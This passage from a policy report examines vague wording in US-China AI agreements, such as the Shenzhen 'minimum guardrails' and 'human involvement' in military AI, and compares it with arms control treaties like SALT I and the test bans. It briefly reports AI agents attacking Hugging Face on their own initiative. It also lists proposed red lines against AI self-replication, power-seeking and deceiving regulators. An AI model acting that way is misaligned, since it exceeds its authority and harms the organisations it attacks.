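As researchers use the term, an "SI incident" would have to involve a superintelligent system, so the July attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify. The White House's meaning is broad enough that any fault in any AI product could qualify, including a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund. Officials presumably intend something between the two, but the term does not specify what. The Chinese text uses "AI incident", which avoids the double meaning but is just as broad as the White House's usage.

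### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

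The agreement does not define minimum guardrails, so the United States might already have them. Before the September summit, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice, which prosecutes crimes under existing law. If that is enough, the agreement requires nothing new. Trump also wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The statements do not strictly contradict each other, but they make Trump's descriptions of China's position weak evidence of what China has accepted.

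The understanding on military decisions comes from Bessent, who described it to CNBC on 20 November. He worded it in three ways, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
- The technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
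- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These versions would permit different weapons. Suppose a naval officer sends armed drones to patrol a strait, and they identify and sink a warship without human approval. The first version forbids this because no human took part in the decision to attack. Under the second, it depends on whether sinking one ship is a "major" action. The third appears to allow it, since an officer launched the operation. The first version also leaves unclear whether a human must approve each attack or only be able to stop it.

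*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that neither government included this agreement in its written statements after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. The agreement covers far more weapons than the 2024 nuclear statement, but its wording is less precise, and the only account of what the leaders agreed comes from an American official.

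### Security threats, competition and non-state actors

Before the September talks, each side had indicated what it thought the talks should cover. In a post around the start of that month, the Chinese state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), set out two principles. The first was that the talks should distinguish between "what constitutes a genuine security threat and what is merely technological competition", and the second was that the United States must first prove that any rules work equally well against its own companies. CCTV also attacked Anthropic by name and suggested that American companies should face investigation and outside audits before Washington asked China to restrict its models.

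Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes the post in translation, says observers widely took it as a signal of China's conditions for the talks. The first principle responds to a real grievance, since Washington justifies its chip export controls as a security measure while Beijing regards them as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Bessent gave this suspicion some support after Shenzhen, when he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

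The American concern was narrower. Bessent repeatedly described the aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. His wording sets the boundary by who has the model, while CCTV's sets it by whether a restriction is really about safety. The table applies both to five cases. Neither government has published answers for these cases, so the table's answers are inferences from their wording.

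| Case | Is it a "genuine security threat"? | Does it put a powerful model in the hands of non-state actors? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to poison a city's water | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese company releases the weights of a model that is very good at hacking | Disputed, because China could call an American objection competition | Yes, because criminals can download it |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face on their own initiative | Probably | No, because no outside group obtained the model |
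| A government's own hackers use a model against a rival's power grid | Yes for the victim, though the attacker might disagree | No |
| The United States blocks sales of advanced chips to China | China would say no, and the United States yes | No |

Both framings clearly cover the criminal attack. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, had named the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing AI risks. In September, Xi proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". They agree on this, but to carry out a promise to stop criminals from using dangerous models, they would still have to decide which models are dangerous.

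Open-weight models are the hardest case. Chinese companies have made them central to their strategy, while American companies mostly sell access to their best models through online services. A strict rule against giving non-state actors powerful models would therefore hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether that was its purpose. Focusing on non-state actors also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI systems.

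The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to write a narrow definition of "genuine security threat" and expand it later. It also argues that the United States has mostly met CCTV's second principle already, because American models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do, and because Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. That seems too generous, since the CCTV post asked for rules that the public can read and the White House has not published the tests in its framework for frontier models.

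The governments also disagree about who else should be involved. At Geneva, China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, which the United States did not endorse. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A definition negotiated by the two countries alone would suit the United States better, but China might find it harder to defend to the developing countries it has been courting.

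### Red lines written by scientists and campaigners

Experts who do not speak for governments have been more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety is a Track 2 dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from rival countries that inform official ones. In March 2024 it brought senior Chinese and Western scientists to Beijing, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They proposed five red lines:

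- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- None should "unduly increase its power and influence".
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four.

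The list covers most of the dangers that governments and companies have since written into their own documents, and it shows that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on wording. But "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave the same gaps as the company thresholds. The red line on cyberattacks covers what a system can do, even if it never does it. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have crossed that line when it solved the Zero Energy simulation, but OpenAI could answer that nobody lost money. The scientists did not specify a test that would settle the argument. At a later meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments for red lines that others could verify.

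The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is more ambitious about enforcement and less specific about content. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree on operational red lines with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. The organisers offered examples, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves, but they proposed no operational thresholds and left governments to choose the red lines. The Shenzhen guardrails, announced six weeks before the deadline, are undefined and fall far short of what the signatories requested.

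### The United Nations and joint tests

The United States and China have each supported the other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and that July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both concern civilian uses, and neither limits what a model may do. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can summarise evidence about dangerous capabilities but may not prescribe policy, so governments would have to set any threshold.

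In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Pakistan, a founding member of a new Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 member countries, warned the council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many countries without leading AI companies share this fear, and CCTV's first principle partly appeals to it. Roytburg notes that what Xi said about human control at the White House the next day was very similar to what several speakers had told the council. Governments can easily repeat such language because it commits them to so little.

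National AI institutes have come closer to a shared test. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members have since run joint exercises on the same models. These exercises mainly helped the institutes find out why their results differed and make their methods more consistent. The institutes did not use them to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 went further because the two governments reported the result together.

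China was not a founding member of the network and took no part in the Kimi K3 assessment. Neither government mentioned joint testing when it announced the dialogue and the incident channel in September. But Chinese evaluators have done similar work on their own. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. This is encouraging, but each laboratory used its own tests, and the same result on a shared test would be stronger evidence.

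### Overlap between American and Chinese documents

In *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted the contents with a scheme adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. When they compared the risks and ways of governing AI that each country's documents discussed, they found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including AI reliability, algorithmic transparency, the value of consulting many groups, and the use of AI to improve safety.

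The study is useful for choosing topics, because officials are more likely to make progress on a subject that both governments already write about. But it cannot show that the governments mean the same thing. Two documents that warn about "loss of control" would count as overlapping even if one referred to a runaway system and the other to terrorists learning to build weapons. The strongest areas of overlap are also mostly about ordinary AI products, and a government can support reliable and transparent AI without deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

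### Which agreements contain an operational threshold

The table includes proposals and tests as well as agreements. Companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds, but each chose its own, so that promise would also have "no" in the third column.

| Item | Who agreed | Operational threshold? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No agreement | No | Any shared text |
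| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | No, though full automation is clearly ruled out | A rule for AI advice, and a way to check |
| Decision to open a dialogue, May 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to China | No | A subject |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | No | A definition of "incident" and a duty to report |
| "Super intelligence" as a shared term, September 2026 | Both leaders, according to the White House | No | A definition |
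| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Trump | No | The guardrails |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | No | A written text, and a meaning for "major" and "involved" |
| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | No | Tests, and figures for "substantially" and "serious" |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Individuals and organisations | No | The red lines themselves |
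| UN resolutions and scientific panel, 2024–2025 | UN member states | No | Any limit on models |
| Joint test of Kimi K3, 2026 | British and American institutes | Partly, because both used the same test | An agreed consequence, and China |
| Document-overlap study, 2025 | No agreement (research) | No | Shared meanings for shared words |

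## How did arms control treaties handle terms the parties could not agree on?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control treaties without agreeing on what an important word meant. In some cases this did little harm, but in others one side deployed a weapon that the other thought the treaty banned. The two governments argued for more than a decade even about a limit stated as a single number, because they had no agreed way to measure compliance with it.

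### The "heavy" missile in SALT I

In the Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. American negotiators also wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing its smaller missiles with much larger ones. Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the agreement did not define "heavy".

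On the day of the signing, the American delegation said it regretted that the Soviet side would not accept a common definition of a heavy missile. Its statement, printed with the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), defined a heavy missile as one with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree.

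The Soviet Union then began replacing its SS-11, the largest light missile of 1972, with the SS-19. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a Heritage Foundation paper critical of the talks, gives the SS-11's volume as 69 cubic metres and the SS-19's as about 100, roughly 45% more. American officials complained in early 1975. But the State Department conceded in a report, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), that the missile's size was "not a violation". The two sides defined "heavy" in the SALT II treaty of 1979, by a missile's launch weight and the weight it could carry. By then the SS-19 was in service, and SALT II never entered into force.

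The same negotiators had more success with a similar term. They agreed that neither side would "significantly" increase the dimensions of its missile silos, and the heads of both delegations confirmed that this meant no more than 10–15%. American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had exceeded that limit. But the limit left unclear how much a silo's volume could grow. Making a silo 15% deeper adds 15% to its volume, making it 15% wider adds 32%, and doing both adds 52%. SALT II replaced the rule with a 32% limit on the increase in volume, according to the American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

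Objections sometimes succeeded even when a treaty's wording was unclear. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement, each country promised not to test air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", meaning as part of a defence against long-range missiles. The United States had also announced its own interpretation of that phrase. In 1973 and 1974 it complained after seeing signs that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking long-range missiles. The Soviet Union denied breaking the treaty, but the activity soon stopped. Giving up some radar tests was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a new missile, which may be why this complaint worked.

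### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed in July 1974. The treaty banned underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The delegations left the choice of number to the two leaders, according to *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, an account by Ifft, the deputy head of the American team.

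The two countries had difficulty measuring each other's tests. Each estimated their size from seismic waves recorded up to thousands of kilometres away, and the strength of those waves depends on the rock as well as the bomb. If an estimate could be wrong by a third in either direction, a reading of 180 kilotons might come from a legal test of 120 or an illegal one of 240. American critics accused Moscow of cheating, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. Scientists could not refute the charge because their data supported estimates on both sides of the limit. British seismologists calculated lower figures by allowing for the harder rock at the Soviet site, and after years of argument, experts accepted that these estimates were more accurate.

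The negotiators had foreseen much of this and agreed to exchange data on the rock at their test sites and the true size of some earlier explosions. They also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. But the exchange could begin only once both countries had ratified the treaty. The Reagan administration rejected it over concerns about verification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. That left the United States without the data that would have eased those concerns.

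The two governments resolved this in 1988 by measuring each other's explosions on site. Technicians drilled a second hole near the bomb and lowered a cable into it. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the wave's speed showed how large the explosion was. A Soviet team measured a test in Nevada in August, and an American team measured one in Kazakhstan in September. The treaty entered into force in December 1990 with new rules that allowed such measurements for any test above 50 kilotons. The joint experiment gave both sides confidence in the method but could not settle the old accusations. Ifft still did not know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States had done so by accident.

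The negotiators also avoided having to judge intent by classifying nuclear explosions by location. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for civilian work, such as putting out oil-well fires, but weapons designers could learn from those explosions too. The two countries therefore declared their weapons test sites and counted any nuclear explosion inside them as a weapons test. Any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful and came under a companion treaty. That treaty also limited individual explosions to 150 kilotons, so neither side could escape the limit by calling a weapons test peaceful.

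### Definitions outside the treaty

In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical drafts of a treaty against using the environment as a weapon, for example by setting off earthquakes. The resulting Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) bans hostile uses that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on another member country, but does not define those words. The negotiators explained them in a separate understanding, which they sent to the UN General Assembly with the draft. "Widespread" means covering several hundred square kilometres, and "long-lasting" means lasting for months or about a season. The definition of "severe" is still vague, since it only requires "serious or significant" disruption or harm.

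The legal status of these definitions is also unclear. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a history by the UN's disarmament office, calls the understandings an integral part of the convention but also says they are not incorporated into it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) says they are not part of the convention. In a declaration in the United Nations treaty series, one country formally adopted the definitions for itself, which would hardly have been necessary if they were clearly binding.

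Some governments tried to clarify or remove the three terms during the negotiations and at later conferences, but never reached consensus. By the first review conference in 1984, no country had used the convention's complaint procedure. The members have not held a review conference since 1992.

Lawyers have mostly argued about a different phrase, "environmental modification technique". Jarose writes in *A Sleeping Giant* (2024) that it is usually read to cover only advanced methods of causing natural disasters. Under that reading, a country that triggered a volcanic eruption could break the treaty, but one that blew up a mountainside to cause an equally destructive landslide would not. Jarose argues for a broader reading that includes burning and poisoning, and points out that member countries have already accepted that widespread use of herbicides may count. Because no country developed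 weapons that cause earthquakes or cyclones, governments have had little reason to settle the question.

### Very small nuclear explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not define a nuclear test, as a British minister confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1999). The lack of a definition matters for very small experiments. Scientists can compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and Evans notes in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT* that the treaty does not cover these "subcritical" tests. A slightly different experiment can start a chain reaction that releases very little energy.

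The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on what the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits, but did so outside its text. According to *The CTBT at 30* (Kimball, 2026), all five have said publicly that the ban covers any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. China's chief negotiator insisted in 1996 that the ban should have no threshold. Kimball leads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, but none of the five has openly tested a nuclear weapon since the CTBT opened for signature.

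In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. The treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the network can reliably identify explosions equal to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and that these events were far smaller. A Norwegian seismology institute could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

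American officials said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In rock, this technique can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-ton test could look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. China called the accusation groundless. Its ambassador in Vienna, quoted by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), said the monitoring organisation had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test.

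The United States and China disagree about what happened, not about what the treaty means. China denies that it set off a nuclear explosion and does not claim that a small one would be legal, so a definition in the text would not settle the dispute. A prompt inspection of Lop Nur might have, but inspections can begin only after the treaty enters into force (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*). That requires ratification by nine more countries, including both of these.

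*U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment meant to help the United States recognise muffled nuclear tests. Better detection could make Washington more certain without persuading Beijing. Kimball instead recommends instruments that would detect a chain reaction at experimental facilities, and extra monitoring stations near the Russian, Chinese and American test sites.

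### Biological weapons and peaceful purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, defines banned agents by their purpose instead of listing them. Under Article I, countries may not develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. This approach suits a technology with many uses, since a laboratory may need the same bacteria to make a vaccine or a weapon. It also keeps the ban current, because a list written in 1972 would have missed viruses that scientists have since learned to build from scratch.

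But nobody can measure a purpose, so an inspector who found a tank of anthrax bacteria would have to work out why it was there. The convention did not provide for routine inspections anyway. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued.

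Negotiators later spent years designing an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials doubted that inspectors would catch cheats and feared that visits would expose companies' trade secrets. Clearer wording would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, because no reasonable reading of "peaceful purposes" could have allowed it. Declared sites solved a similar problem for nuclear explosions, but they would not have worked here because ordinary laboratories around the world handle dangerous germs.

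### What separated the cases

| Treaty | Could anyone measure the disputed thing? | Could both sides see the measurement? | Did the main obligation depend on an unclear term? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Yes, as volume or weight | Mostly, through their own intelligence | Yes, for the limit on larger missiles | The Soviet Union legally deployed the SS-19 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Yes, but poorly from a distance | Not until 1988 | No | Years of accusations, then agreed measurements |
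| ENMOD | Area and duration, but not severity | Probably | Yes | Little use of the treaty |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Yes, except for very small explosions | Yes, for larger explosions | No, the doubt concerned very small tests | No open tests by the five powers, but a dispute over a small event |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Yes | A secret Soviet programme |

SALT I is the clearest warning for AI companies and governments about undefined terms. Its negotiators defined "significantly" as a percentage in the rule on silos, and that limit apparently held. The American statement on heavy missiles used the same word without a figure, and the Soviet Union ignored it. Company thresholds for help with weapons depend on similarly vague words, which a developer eager to release a model could interpret as generously as the Soviet Union interpreted "heavy".

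An unclear term does less damage when it affects only borderline cases. Nobody doubts that a ten-kiloton explosion breaks the nuclear test ban, so governments can argue about very small nuclear experiments without renegotiating the treaty. The 2024 American and Chinese statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is similar, since the only doubt is whether AI may advise the person deciding.

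The 150-kiloton limit shows that rivals need to agree on how to measure a threshold as well as on the number. An estimate of a model's yearly harm in dollars is like a seismic estimate of a distant explosion, because both depend on assumptions that a rival can dispute. A hacking test that two governments run on the same model is more like measuring the explosion on site with a cable in a second hole.

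Five treaties are too few to establish a general rule, and the parties' motives may have mattered more than the wording. The Soviet Union badly wanted the SS-19, whereas no country seems to have wanted an earthquake weapon enough to build one. AI developers and their governments badly want more capable models, so they have a strong incentive to exploit unclear terms.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

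A missile silo takes a long time to build and stays in one place. Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on detailed procedures for dismantling old launchers so that nobody could quickly reactivate them. When the Soviet Union fell behind on dismantling 41 launchers in 1976, it admitted the delay and agreed to an American demand that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials until it caught up. No comparable procedure exists for software. A developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive in another building. Developers also cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

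AI also changes much faster than the weapons in these treaties. Negotiators needed seven years to define a heavy missile, and the threshold treaty took 16 years to enter into force. They could wait that long because a 150-kiloton explosion was the same size in 1990 as in 1974. By contrast, the British hacking test that no model had passed before 2026 was becoming too easy by December. A model's abilities can also grow after its release, when users give it better tools or more computing power. An AI threshold would therefore need regular revision, and the parties could disagree over each change.

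Governments owned the missiles and bombs covered by the nuclear treaties, and their own agencies collected most of the evidence. For AI, most of the evidence is held by private companies, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that even they may not know what their models have done.

The SALT governments took their complaints to a joint commission that met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both sides agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators in 1979 that this confidentiality had made the discussions more candid. An AI company would find it harder to speak freely, because a court could order it to hand over its records of such discussions. California is already suing OpenAI over that attack, so the company's lawyers would have good reason to limit what it told even its own government.

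## Does vague wording help or hinder cooperation?

Vague wording helps rivals start talking about AI, but it causes trouble once one of them has to act on what the other promised. The United States and China have left important terms undefined in every AI agreement they have made, and a demand for exact definitions might well have prevented some of those agreements. A channel for reporting incidents needs more precise wording because officials have to decide within hours whether to use it. If the two governments interpret the rule for when to use it differently, they will misinterpret each other's silence.

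### Constructive ambiguity

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for deliberately vague wording that lets parties who disagree sign the same text. Troitskiy, in *When is ‘Enough’ Enough?*, defines ambiguity as a lack of clarity about the meaning of an important part of a deal, and argues that it can help negotiators reach agreement. One of Troitskiy's examples is the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. The February 2015 agreement required foreign forces to leave Ukraine but did not specify whose forces it meant. Russia, which denied having troops there, could therefore sign it and later maintain that it had no obligations. The fighting became less intense, but the dispute over each side's obligations lasted until Russia's full invasion in 2022.

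Vague rules can also be better than none. Papic, a law professor in Belgrade, explains that they leave room for disagreement while still regulating a contested issue at least minimally. Papic discusses UN Security Council Resolution 2249, which in 2015 called on countries to take "all necessary measures" against Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. The resolution did not settle whether countries could legally bomb Syria without its government's consent, which allowed governments that disagreed about this to all vote for it.

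Both sides have to know that the wording is ambiguous. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging ambiguity in foreign relations* calls ambiguity a force for good when the parties practise it "consensually". If an American negotiator promised to prevent loss of control without knowing that the Chinese term, *shikong*, is broader, that would be a misunderstanding.

*Constructive Ambiguity*, Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai's study of intellectual property licences, finds that ambiguity is often efficient at the periphery of a deal but generally unwarranted at its core. It separates core from periphery by how likely an issue is to arise, how much it matters and how soon it will come up. By this standard, an AI agreement could leave "self-awareness" undefined, since no government needs to act on it soon. "Incident" belongs to the core, since AI agents are already breaking into other organisations' computers. The case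 for precision is stronger between rival states than between companies, because companies can ask a court to interpret an unclear clause.

### What vague wording has made possible

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI. Lau noted in *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring* that this consensus gave no specifics on military AI and that the two countries had no common definition of such systems. Their officials still met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. If Biden and Xi had insisted on defining "advanced AI" first, the talks might never have started.

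Even the nuclear statement took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the statement doesn't cover AI in nuclear command systems. Including that would presumably have taken much longer.

Governments also find it easier to endorse a principle in their own words than to sign a joint declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that at an international summit on military AI, China called for weapons to remain under human control, but neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute, quoted by SCMP, considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now, although countries broadly agreed that humans must control the use of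 force.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the two governments should not negotiate limits yet. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with each country acting for its own reasons. Their model is the 2024 nuclear statement. Each president already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons, so the two sides had to negotiate only when and where to say so. If neither side's restraint depends on the other's, neither needs a definition precise enough to catch the other cheating. This is a good argument for promises that each country would keep anyway, but it does not help with promises that require a sacrifice, such as holding back a profitable model, because a government would want to know that its rival was making the same sacrifice.

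Negotiating precise terms can also reveal secrets. If American negotiators proposed a ban on AI that exploits unknown software flaws without human approval, China's answer might show whether it had such a tool. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* writes that Chinese cybersecurity contractors admit they have nothing comparable to Anthropic's Mythos, but the Chinese government may not want to confirm that to Washington.

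Some precise commitments would reveal much less. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes that the United States and China test any AI used for nuclear or crisis decisions before deploying it, for example to check whether it tends to recommend escalation. Neither would have to share its models, code or classified data, but each would have to believe the other had done the tests.

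Vague terms also last longer in a fast-moving field. Britain's test of whether AI can carry out a simulated attack on a company network went from unbeaten to nearly obsolete within a year, whereas the term "human control" has needed no revision since 2024. A precise definition written too early could be unworkable. A rule that a person must approve every shot might suit a long-range missile, but a ship defending itself against incoming missiles has only seconds to respond.

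Finally, an exact limit lets companies design products that fall just below it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its restricted A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The government had to rewrite the rule a year later. A ban on "chips useful for advanced AI" would have been harder to design around, but exporters and customs officers would have struggled to apply it.

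### Different weapons under the same promise

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University makes the most direct argument against vague wording. In September 2026, Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a pair of papers under the Brookings title *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a Track 2 dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) summarises their proposals.

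Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang proposed red lines against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, and also proposed protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

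Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, the two countries could use the same phrase to justify different levels of autonomy in their weapons.

Official US and Chinese wording on autonomous weapons leaves plenty of room for interpretation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which an officer might exercise before launching a weapon. In 2022, China gave UN negotiators a list of features that make an autonomous weapon unacceptable, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. A weapon that chooses its own targets but has an off switch might therefore be acceptable. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) found two relevant principles in Chinese writing on the subject: the Communist Party should lead human control, and ambiguity should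 be used strategically to balance international cooperation with national security.

The problem goes beyond these two countries' wording. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concludes that the lack of shared definitions of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" is holding back rules on AI and nuclear weapons. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

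The Shenzhen understanding, as Treasury Secretary Bessent described it, has the weakness that worried Jiang. Three armies might use AI-guided drones against tanks in different ways. In the first, an officer studies an image of each tank and approves the strike. In the second, an officer marks an area on a map, and for six hours the drones attack any tank they find there. In the third, the drones select targets by themselves, and an officer has ten seconds to cancel each strike. All three armies could say that a human was "involved", but only the first requires a person to look at a target before the drone attacks it.

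Chinese military statements would not show which of these China accepts. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson said that "all relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The word "relevant" leaves China free to decide which weapons the requirement covers.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, found that the number of articles in the Chinese military's official newspaper stating that commanders keep final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But the newspaper also says commanders may delegate limited autonomy if they can still intervene, which could describe the second and third armies. Lim argues that Xi may be hoping AI will make up for the experienced commanders he has purged. An inexperienced officer who approves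 whatever the software recommends would still satisfy a rule that a human must be involved.

The Shenzhen wording was probably good enough for a summit. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the two countries' competition over AI. A demand to define "involved" would have led straight to a discussion of each side's weapons.

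The danger is that someone might rely on the two presidents' promise that a human would always be involved. If Chinese drones malfunctioned and attacked an American ship, American commanders who believed the promise might conclude that a Chinese officer had ordered the strike. They would then be more likely to retaliate than if China had promised nothing.

Vague wording can also lower companies' standards. Suppose three developers promise not to release any model that "significantly" helps people make weapons. One privately interprets this as raising an attacker's chance of success by 20%, another as 50% and the third as 100%. Each then builds a model that raises the chance by 80%. The third releases its model, while the other two hold theirs back and lose customers. The next year, the other two adopt the third company's interpretation. No company has broken its promise, but two of them now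 apply a much higher limit. With a published limit of 50%, the third company's release would have been a clear breach.

### Vague terms, secret criteria and missing tests

People often call an AI rule vague when the problem is that its criteria are secret or that nobody can check compliance. These problems need different solutions.

| Problem | Example | Who knows where the limit is? | What would help |
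|---|---|---|---|
| Vague term | The "minimum guardrails" agreed at Shenzhen | Nobody | A definition |
| Secret criteria | The unpublished tests in the US framework for frontier models | The US government | Publishing the tests, or showing them to the other side |
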